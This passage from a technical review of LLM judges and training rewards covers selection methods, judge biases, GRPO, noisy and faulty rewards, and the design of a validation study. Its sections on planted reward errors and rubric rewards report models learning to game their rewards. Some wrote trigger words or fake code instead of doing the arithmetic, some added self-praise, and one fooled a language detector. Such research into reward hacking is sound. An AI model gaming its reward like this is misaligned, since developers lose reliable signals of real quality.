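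| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with six comparisons | Recovery with four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The six comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the separate scores. But this test is weak evidence against direct comparison. Four comparisons did better than six with both judges, even though six contain more information, so chance may explain some of the differences. GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% with separate scores is nearly four times its result in the main study, which suggests that these 40 prompts were unusual or that the measurements are not comparable.

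For decisions about single answers, other studies mostly favour comparing answers over scoring each one separately. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* had two judges assess six candidate replies to each of 300 situations. The two judges' estimates of how much better a reply was than its alternatives correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly, and at 0.36 when they scored replies separately. To reach a correlation of 0.8, a developer would need to average about seven separate scores per reply, but fewer than two comparisons. The judges could agree because they make the same mistakes, but comparisons also matched human rankings somewhat better, at 0.73 against 0.63 to 0.69 for separate scores. For translation, Wu and colleagues found that pairwise voting beat keeping the draft with the highest individual score.

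Comparing answers mostly loses its advantage over scoring them separately when the goal is to rank systems. In *JuStRank*, judges usually did worse when they compared each answer with a fixed answer from an older GPT-4 model than when they scored it separately. Remeli and Hardt found the two methods about equally good on average, with comparison better mainly when the judge was weak. This would make sense if comparison mainly removes ties and random error, because averaging over many prompts already removes most of their effect.

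Comparing drafts in pairs also has drawbacks. Twenty drafts make 190 pairs, and a comparison does not show how much better the winner is. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that losing this information can be worthwhile, since small gaps on a 0–100 scale are hard to interpret and the scale may drift between prompts.

A judge may also favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured this as part of a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly balanced.

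Judging each pair several times in the same order would not have revealed the problem. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, because it usually made the same biased choice each time. Judging each pair again with the answers swapped does reveal the problem, but it doubles the number of judgments. A developer can then treat a pair as tied if the verdict changes. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, swapping changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. It changed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on JudgeBench.

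Length, another well-known source of bias, had almost no effect. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues gave the judges only one set of instructions, so other instructions might give a different result.

### Calibration and repeated scoring

*Calibration* adjusts a judge's scores to match known quality more closely. If answers that score 90 have an average quality of 0.7, calibration replaces the 90 with 0.7. This can improve an estimate of a system's average quality, but it cannot improve best-of-n selection if it leaves the answers in the same order.

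Landesberg confirmed this with the five judges. Calibration that kept the order raised the pooled correlation by an average of 23%, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. This can mislead developers who track pooled correlation, because the judge appears much better while its choices hardly change.

Another version of the calibration also used answer length, which can change the order of answers and break ties. Recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Breaking the judge's ties by length was slightly better than breaking them at random, but many of the new decisions were wrong.

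Scoring each answer several times and averaging the results is another way to break ties. Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 500 prompts. With five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Giving extra scores only to the top two answers, and only when they were close, reached 51.0% with about eight judge calls per prompt instead of twenty. Removing most first-place ties helped only a little because random variation in the scores can also break a tie in favour of the worse answer.

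In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had each of 12 open judges score every answer to 5,000 prompts ten times. Even for the most consistent judges, only 70% to 80% of the scores matched the most common score for that answer. For the least consistent, 40% to 50% did.

Their judges also tied often. When Llama 3.3 70B scored answers from 1 to 5, it agreed with GPT-4's preference in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42.5%. A scale from 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1%. A wider scale helps only if the judge uses the full range, and these scores bunched near the top because most answers look good when judged alone.

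Girrbach and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score before it writes one down:

Score = Σᵢ i × P(i), over all scores i on the scale

A judge that gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 8 and 0.4 to a score of 9 would usually write "8". The formula gives 8.4, which can separate the answer from one with a weighted score of 8.1. The result is close to the average of very many repeated scores but takes only one call.

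To test this for selection, the team collected answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking of the answers with a ranking by GPT-5-Mini. The values are Spearman correlations, which compare ranks:

| Judge | Scores from 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 |

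The method helped three of the judges but made Qwen3 14B worse than using no judge, so a developer needs to check it on each judge. Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities the method requires. The reference ranking came from another language model, GPT-5-Mini, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

Asking the judge to reason before scoring does not reliably help either. On 300 of Landesberg's prompts, telling the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35% and made it use about 45 times as many tokens.

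### Sending uncertain cases to a better judge

A developer may be able to afford a better judge, or a person, for some prompts but not all. The difficulty is to find the prompts on which a second opinion would improve the choice most. Landesberg simulated this on 500 prompts, using the reference scores as a perfect second judge for a quarter of them. These are the average qualities of the selected answers:

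| How the prompts were chosen | Average quality |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 |
| Smallest lead of the top answer over the second | 0.800 |
| Widest uncertainty interval | 0.808 |
| Best possible choice of prompts | 0.836 |

The lead was almost useless because it was nearly always zero. Even a clear lead was a poor guide, because GPT-5 was wrong only slightly less often on those prompts, and its errors there tended to cause a greater loss in quality.

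Asking GPT-5 for a 95% interval around each score worked better. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their width still helped identify the prompts where a second judge would be most useful. Choosing prompts by interval width achieved 26% of the possible improvement over choosing them at random. The variation among five repeated scores was about as informative. A real second judge would make mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice than in this simulation.

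### Accuracy on single verdicts

These methods can bring out what a judge is able to detect, but they don't help much when it fails to notice that an answer is wrong. Published agreement figures are a poor guide to how often that happens. In Norman and colleagues' study, the 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, leaving out those that people had called ties. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's κ instead, which corrects for agreement by chance:

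κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. On MT-Bench, judges with about 85% agreement had a κ of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement of about one third, but with those numbers the formula gives 0.78. The κ values seem to include comparisons that people called ties, and the judges probably named a winner in many of them. Naming a winner in a tie does no harm in best-of-n selection, where either of two equally good answers will do, so a low κ on MT-Bench may understate how good a judge is for this purpose.

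A more serious problem is that a judge's results on one benchmark poorly predict its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges by κ on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it chose the correct answer 66% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 96% of the time, although the two models' agreement with people on MT-Bench differed by less than one percentage point. A developer selecting answers to mathematics or coding questions would learn little from MT-Bench about which of the two to use.

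Choosing among several solutions to difficult problems is harder still. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 70 research-level mathematics problems. Each had nine solutions written by language models, four correct and five wrong, so a random choice would be correct 44% of the time. The solution that GPT-OSS-120B scored highest was correct 67.2% of the time, a recovery of about 41% of the possible improvement over random choice. The judge had already scored each solution 64 times, so more repetition was unlikely to help much. AceMath-72B-RM, a reward model specialised in mathematics, chose a correct solution only 8.2% of the time, far less often than random choice would.

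Son and colleagues also gave each candidate solution to a model as a worked example and measured how often the model then solved closely related problems with known answers. A correct solution should contain a method that works on those problems too. Choosing the solution that helped most raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 67.2% to 76.3%, and recovery to about 57%. This check relies on a measurable result rather than an opinion about the solution, but it needs related problems with known answers. In this study, mathematicians wrote up to two for each original problem and were paid about $600 for each set of problems and solutions.

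## What a score must get right to serve as a training reward

An LLM judge's scores change the model when they serve as training rewards, but not when they are only used to select among its answers. In training, each score also changes how the model later answers other inputs, so the judge's mistakes may cancel out over many updates or add up.

### How training uses a reward

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models with rewards. For each input, the model writes a group of outputs, and the proxy gives each output i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates the output's *advantage*:

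Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative advantages less likely. Ignoring ε, these are the advantages for three groups of four outputs:

| Input | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
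|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.224 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Hard | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.224 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Outputs almost equal | 0.603, 0.601, 0.599, 0.597 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The easy and hard inputs produce the same advantages because subtracting the mean removes any offset between inputs. A proxy could score every output for the hard input 0.3 too low without changing what the model learns. Pooled agreement is therefore as poor a guide for GRPO as it is for selection.

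In the last group, dividing by the standard deviation makes differences of a few thousandths count as much as differences of a few tenths. If the four outputs are equally good, those differences are noise, and the algorithm enlarges them a hundredfold relative to the other groups.

Developers have changed the algorithm partly for such reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, describes two variants. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups in which every output has the same reward. The model learns nothing from such groups because all their advantages are zero. A judge that often gives tied scores therefore wastes outputs, but the ties do not mislead the model.

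The opposite fault is to separate outputs that should tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for this fault with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with a wider gap between right and wrong than among the correct colours. If a GRPO group contains only correct answers, a slight preference for "red" becomes a full-sized advantage.

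*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) also uses differences within an input. Given preference pairs, which the proxy can label, the model learns to minimise

Loss = log(1 + e^(−β[Δ(better) − Δ(worse)]))

where Δ is the amount by which training has raised the logarithm of an output's probability, and β is a constant. Only the label matters here, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

The proxy itself can learn from such differences. Like *PEAR*, *Remedy* trains a translation metric on pairs of translations of the same source, using the loss

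Loss = log(1 + e^(−[r(better) − r(worse) − (h(better) − h(worse))]))

where r is the metric's score and h is the human score. The difficulty of the source again cancels out. The scores grew without limit in early attempts, and the team added a penalty for scores outside the range from −3 to 3. It reports that translation models improved consistently when this metric replaced XCOMET as the training reward.

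### Two rewards with equal agreement

A developer might object that training does not need accurate scores for single outputs. A model learns from thousands of updates, so independent scoring errors should largely cancel, as they do in a system's average score.

To test this objection, suppose that quality h and length L vary independently among the outputs for one input, each with a standard deviation of 1. One reward adds random error e, also with a standard deviation of 1, and another favours long outputs:

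Random reward = h + 1.73e

Length reward = h + 1.73L

Both have a within-input correlation of 0.5 with quality. If everything is normally distributed, both also have a recovery of 50% in best-of-n selection, so they would rank equally in a study of selection.

They differ in what they teach. A small training update shifts the average of any feature in proportion to the feature's covariance with the advantage:

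| Reward | Push on quality | Push on length |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0 on average |
| Length | 0.50 | 0.87 |

In a batch of 256 outputs, the random reward pushes length up or down by about 0.06 by chance. But the direction varies from batch to batch, so the average push over 400 updates is only about 0.003. The length reward pushes length up by about 0.87 every time, so more updates make it more certain that the model learns to write longer outputs.

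Longer outputs may do no harm at first. Suppose readers dislike only outputs more than three standard deviations longer than the original average. About one original output in 740 is that long, so a validation set would contain very few. If training keeps raising length and quality at constant rates, the average output reaches that length by the time quality, apart from the effect of length, has risen by 1.7 standard deviations.

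The objection therefore applies to the random reward but not to the length reward. To judge a training reward, a developer needs to know whether the reward's errors can be predicted from features that the model can change.

### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO when each output is either correct or wrong and the reward is 1 or 0. The result depends on Youden's index:

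J = (share of correct outputs rewarded) − (share of wrong outputs rewarded)

If p is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is again the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer until they disappear. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong outputs take over.

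Suppose a reward accepts 80% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3. When half of the outputs are wrong, the formula implies that the model learns at about 31% of the speed it would with a perfect reward. In this theory, the model still reaches the same end point.

Real training runs stop earlier. Gupta and Joshi list results from code-generation experiments by Rad's team with J at 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most reward errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 when it was trained on a clean reward. A KL penalty can make this drop in performance permanent, because the model settles where the weakened reward balances the penalty.

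Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between models. In another experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

The way errors are distributed within a group matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. These are its best validation scores with an error rate of 10%:

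| Errors | Best score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 4 |
| All results for a whole group reversed | 0.891 | 6 |
| All results for single outputs reversed | 0.864 | 2 |

Reversing the scores of a whole group also reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update still points in the right direction, at 80% of its normal size. Errors on single outputs can create differences where there should be none. If the reward rejects one of four correct outputs, that output gets an advantage of −1.73, although the model had nothing to learn from the group. These spurious updates cancel out over time but make training noisier.

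The evidence does not establish a safe error rate. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one percentage point of the clean runs, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one checker's errors on outputs from Qwen2.5 models clustered within groups, possibly in part because some prompts are harder than others. Taking a majority vote among several checkers does not address clustering within a single checker's verdicts. When a checker misjudges a whole group in the same way, the rewards may all tie, in which case the model learns nothing from that group rather than learning something wrong.

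Wrong answer keys are more harmful than random reversals. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports 8–10% lower accuracy after training on noisy rather than clean data. Training with every label wrong did no better than rewarding the correct answer format alone. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes. Training therefore rewarded errors the model already tended to make, which explains much of the apparent conflict with Plesner and colleagues' results.

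### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted predictable errors in a reward for decimal arithmetic. In one experiment, the reward accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", even if the answer was wrong, and in another it did the same for "python".

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean reward, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The model trained with "Certainly" mostly put the word before ordinary reasoning. The one trained with "python" wrote code-like text, invented a result for it and stopped doing the arithmetic.

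To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the *conditional advantage* of a feature:

C = average true advantage of the outputs that contain the feature

The true advantage comes from a perfect reward, so C is positive when the feature usually accompanies correct answers. The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found this general pattern:

| Phrase at the start of training | Usually accompanies correct answers | Usually accompanies wrong answers |
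|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy stops rising early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The phrase spreads and accuracy stops rising early | The phrase disappears with little effect |

A developer could not have predicted from the error rates which of two rewards would produce the better model. One reward accepted answers close to the correct number, whether too high or too low. The other accepted close answers on only one side. The one-sided reward made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

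Wrong rejections were less damaging, even in an extreme case. One reward rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo3-7B repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language of its answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted similar errors in an LLM judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on the judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an output had a chosen feature. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. These are the results for instruction following:

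| Reward | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Later benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 31.7 |
| Judge without bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| Bonus for certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful outputs during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. Those features appeared sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with good answers. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, so a short test run could have missed it.

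The model also had to be able to produce the feature. When asked directly for the favoured format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format spread more slowly than the other features once the model had discovered it.

Models can also learn to exploit scoring faults that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that often passed answers containing only a stock opening phrase. After a model was trained with that judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

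### Reward-model overoptimisation

In a classic 2022 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of such errors. They used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. This let them measure target quality cheaply while they optimised a smaller model's score.

They expressed the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two curves to the gain in quality:

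Gain from best-of-n selection = d(α − βd)

Gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between selection and reinforcement learning. With both methods, quality rises and then falls as optimisation continues, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for selection and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

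Best-of-n selection moves only a short distance along its curve. Its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is at most about 0.8 for four outputs and 2.4 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning can go much further, so it has more opportunity to pass the peak.

These curves describe the models of 2022 and are not a reliable forecast of a training run today. But Coste and colleagues repeated the set-up with other models in 2023 and found overoptimisation again, including when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

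A larger reward model still helped in a more recent comparison. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made outputs longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The model trained with the larger reward model also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics test.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained model

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answers with known labels. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on it strongly predicted how well a reward model worked for best-of-n selection. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy helped but was not sufficient. Results could degrade considerably when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families.

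Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper example. They used two judges with almost equal accuracy to train the same model, Qwen3-8B:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Correct HelpSteer3 verdicts with unsound reasons | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 40.0% | Improved |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 59.0% | Collapsed |

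The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the results differed. To see why, the team had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's stated reasons with reference reasons. One judge, for example, correctly preferred a sympathetic reply to a cold one, but gave the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A model trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic.

Across the judges compared, the trained model's quality correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned. This contrast probably overstates the advantage of checking reasons, because there were few judges, their accuracies on HelpSteer3 lay within about three percentage points, and the single collapsed run could strongly affect the correlations. Gemini 3 Pro also produced the reference reasons, and a judge's stated reasons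 may not be what determined its verdict.

The team's training experiment is better evidence. They trained some judges to reach correct verdicts and others to reach them for sound reasons. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the second method raised the average score of the model trained with them from 59.4 to 61.7, although the two kinds of judge differed by less than one point in accuracy on HelpSteer3.

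Other studies also find that average accuracy is an incomplete measure. Gehrmann cites Frick and colleagues, who found that a pessimistic summary of a reward model's results predicted the trained model's quality better than the average did. He also cites Wen, Kim and their colleagues among researchers who traced poor agreement between reward-model scores and trained models to faults in the reward model.

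Training on an accurate reward can also be slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that training can be extremely slow if the reward gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the model is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward with wider gaps between scores may produce a better model in the same time. The gaps depend on which outputs the model writes, so one reward may suit some models and not others. GRPO widens small gaps by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, but this also widens gaps caused by noise.

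Gehrmann argues that researchers would notice such problems sooner if they treated reward models and evaluation metrics as one subject. Fewer than 10% of the citations he examined were between the two fields. He also tested COMETKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. COMETKiwi chose the better English–Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did much better on Chinese–English, with 77% against COMETKiwi's 59%.

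Gehrmann criticises reward-model benchmarks for reporting accuracy without checking whether the sizes of score differences are meaningful. He likens this accuracy to system-level agreement, which is only partly fair because choosing among four answers to one prompt is a within-input comparison. However, when the answers come from different models, a reward model can choose correctly by recognising differences between those models. Those differences are absent in GRPO, which compares outputs from a single model.

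A developer could skip the benchmark and test the reward by training a model with it, but one successful run is not enough to show that the reward works. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model had probably already seen many of the problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text. A fair test therefore needs a second model family, newer problems and a comparison with random rewards.

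### Rubric rewards

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers often give an LLM judge a rubric for each prompt and usually calculate the reward as

Reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A score can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models checked the criteria that each judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. The team counted a judge's decision to credit a criterion as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

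| Judge | Subject | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. But a developer who saw only that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited one medical criterion in ten would hardly expect most of the later gains to be false. The reward it gave kept rising, while the trained model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Common mistakes included crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

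The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. After a model was trained with it on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

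The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. A more accurate judge would still reward those additions, so correcting the fault would require a better rubric.

### Outputs that move away from the validation data

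As training changes a model's outputs, the score may become less accurate than it was on earlier outputs. In the length example, nearly all outputs could eventually have lengths that the validation set barely covered.

Signs of this loss of accuracy also appear outside the rubric experiments. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That study compared different models rather than following one through training, so it shows only that accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the outputs. The survey found little direct measurement of how checkers' errors change during training.

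A developer can look for the problem by regularly scoring new outputs with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using prompts unlike those in training and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The size of the gap at any one time means little, because one judge may give higher scores overall.

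Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. It tracked the reference judges' scores in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of when those scores reached theirs. Researchers can use it to help decide when to stop training, but not to detect a fault in the rubric.

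Training rewards alone don't show a developer which accepted outputs are wrong, because correct and wrongly accepted outputs both receive a 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available in ordinary training cannot, in general, identify wrongly accepted outputs or guarantee that they become rarer without losing correct ones.

Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Averaging repeated scores from one judge removes random error, which training largely averages out anyway, but not the judge's preference for longer outputs. Different judges can share such preferences. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

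Ensembles of reward models have had some success against overoptimisation. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used either the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement, which almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection and reduced it in reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?*, from the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but could not prevent it where all the reward models made the same mistake.

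Limiting how far training moves the model from its original version keeps its outputs closer to those in the validation set. A KL penalty does this, but it restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty did not improve quality at a given distance from the original model, so in their experiments it worked much like stopping training early.

New labels on the model's current outputs address the reward's errors directly. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty reward with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect reward every tenth step restored most of the lost progress where accuracy had only stopped rising, but where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the rewarded word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

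Retraining the judge can also help, although a model may find new faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted some empty or meaningless answers. After its developers retrained it on examples of the problem, the average number of wrong acceptances during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. A new search still found text that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

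Moya and colleagues propose checking whether only some outputs are correct and using the results to adjust the training update. If the adjustment outweighs the faulty reward, it makes wrongly accepted outputs less likely and correct ones more likely. In their experiments, including one with a language model, partial checking reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

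## Designing a validation study for use on single outputs

Moya and colleagues' checks correct a reward during training. A developer can find many faults earlier by comparing the proxy's scores with careful human judgements of the outputs it will score. This takes eight steps, from writing down the decision to setting rules for stopping and retesting.

All of them use the same invented example. A retailer translates product texts from English into Japanese and publishes its translation model's first draft. It is considering generating eight drafts of each text and publishing the one an LLM judge scores highest. The wages, scores and results are fictional, but the labelling times come from a real study.

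### Write down the decision

Kane's method starts with the claim behind a decision. Comparing systems, filtering, selecting and training each depend on a different claim. The retailer's claim is that the draft with the highest judge score will be better, on average, than the first draft.

The retailer also needs a rule for accepting the claim. It decides that a gain of less than 3 points on a 100-point scale would not be worth the extra computing, so the whole 95% interval for the gain must lie above 3. For safety warnings, where a bad translation could injure someone, the interval must lie above zero. The retailer sets this rule before anyone sees the results, because a study like this produces a dozen different measures and one of them will usually look good.

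The baseline should be whatever the developer does now. The retailer's first draft is a random sample from the same model as the other seven, so its expected quality is the average for all eight. A developer who currently uses greedy decoding would have to include the greedy output in the study, because it may be better than a random sample.

### Draw candidates from the real generator

The study should use the same model, settings and number of drafts per text that the developer plans to use. Published test sets are a poor substitute because they mix outputs from many systems. The retailer takes a random sample of 400 recent texts, of which 320 are ordinary descriptions and 80 are safety warnings, and has its model write eight drafts of each.

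The validation study should also run the judge the way it will be used. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an LLM judge that scores up to 20 segments in one batch to reduce costs. A segment may get a different score in a batch than it would alone, so a developer who plans to score in batches should validate the judge that way.

If the model has already been trained on the proxy or a related one, its current outputs will show the effects. If training has not begun, a developer can preview optimised outputs by generating hundreds per input and examining the highest-scoring ones. A short pilot training run is better, because training can produce outputs that the original model would almost never write.

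### Label drafts of the same text together

People can compare drafts more easily when they see several at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this with professional translators, who marked the errors in English–Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two translators | Average difference when one translator scored a translation twice |
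|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Showing three translations at once saved 31% of the time and brought different translators' scores closer together, but it did not clearly make each translator's own scores more consistent. A strong translation also slightly lowered the scores of the others on the screen, so a developer should randomize which translations appear together.

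The retailer shows four drafts per screen, so each text takes two screens. Two translators score every draft, and each rescores half of 40 randomly chosen texts without being told that they are repeats. That makes 6,720 scores in total. At 59.3 seconds each, they take about 111 hours and cost about $6,600 at $60 an hour.

The same translator should score all eight drafts of a text. When ten annotators scored the same translations for *Hy-MT3*, the standard deviation of their scores for one translation averaged 15.57 points. Some of that spread comes from some annotators being stricter than others, and that part cancels out when one person scores all the drafts.

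Using a second LLM judge for the labels would be cheaper and would probably give more consistent scores, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate. The Hunyuan team's own judge, TransRubric, had an average standard deviation of only 3.31 points across ten runs, yet it put about two in five pairs of translations in the wrong order.

### Allow for more than one right rating

Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, one draft may be shorter and another more complete, and which is better may depend on where the text will appear. Most studies force raters to choose one answer even if they consider several reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) instead ask raters for a *response set*, which contains every answer that could reasonably apply.

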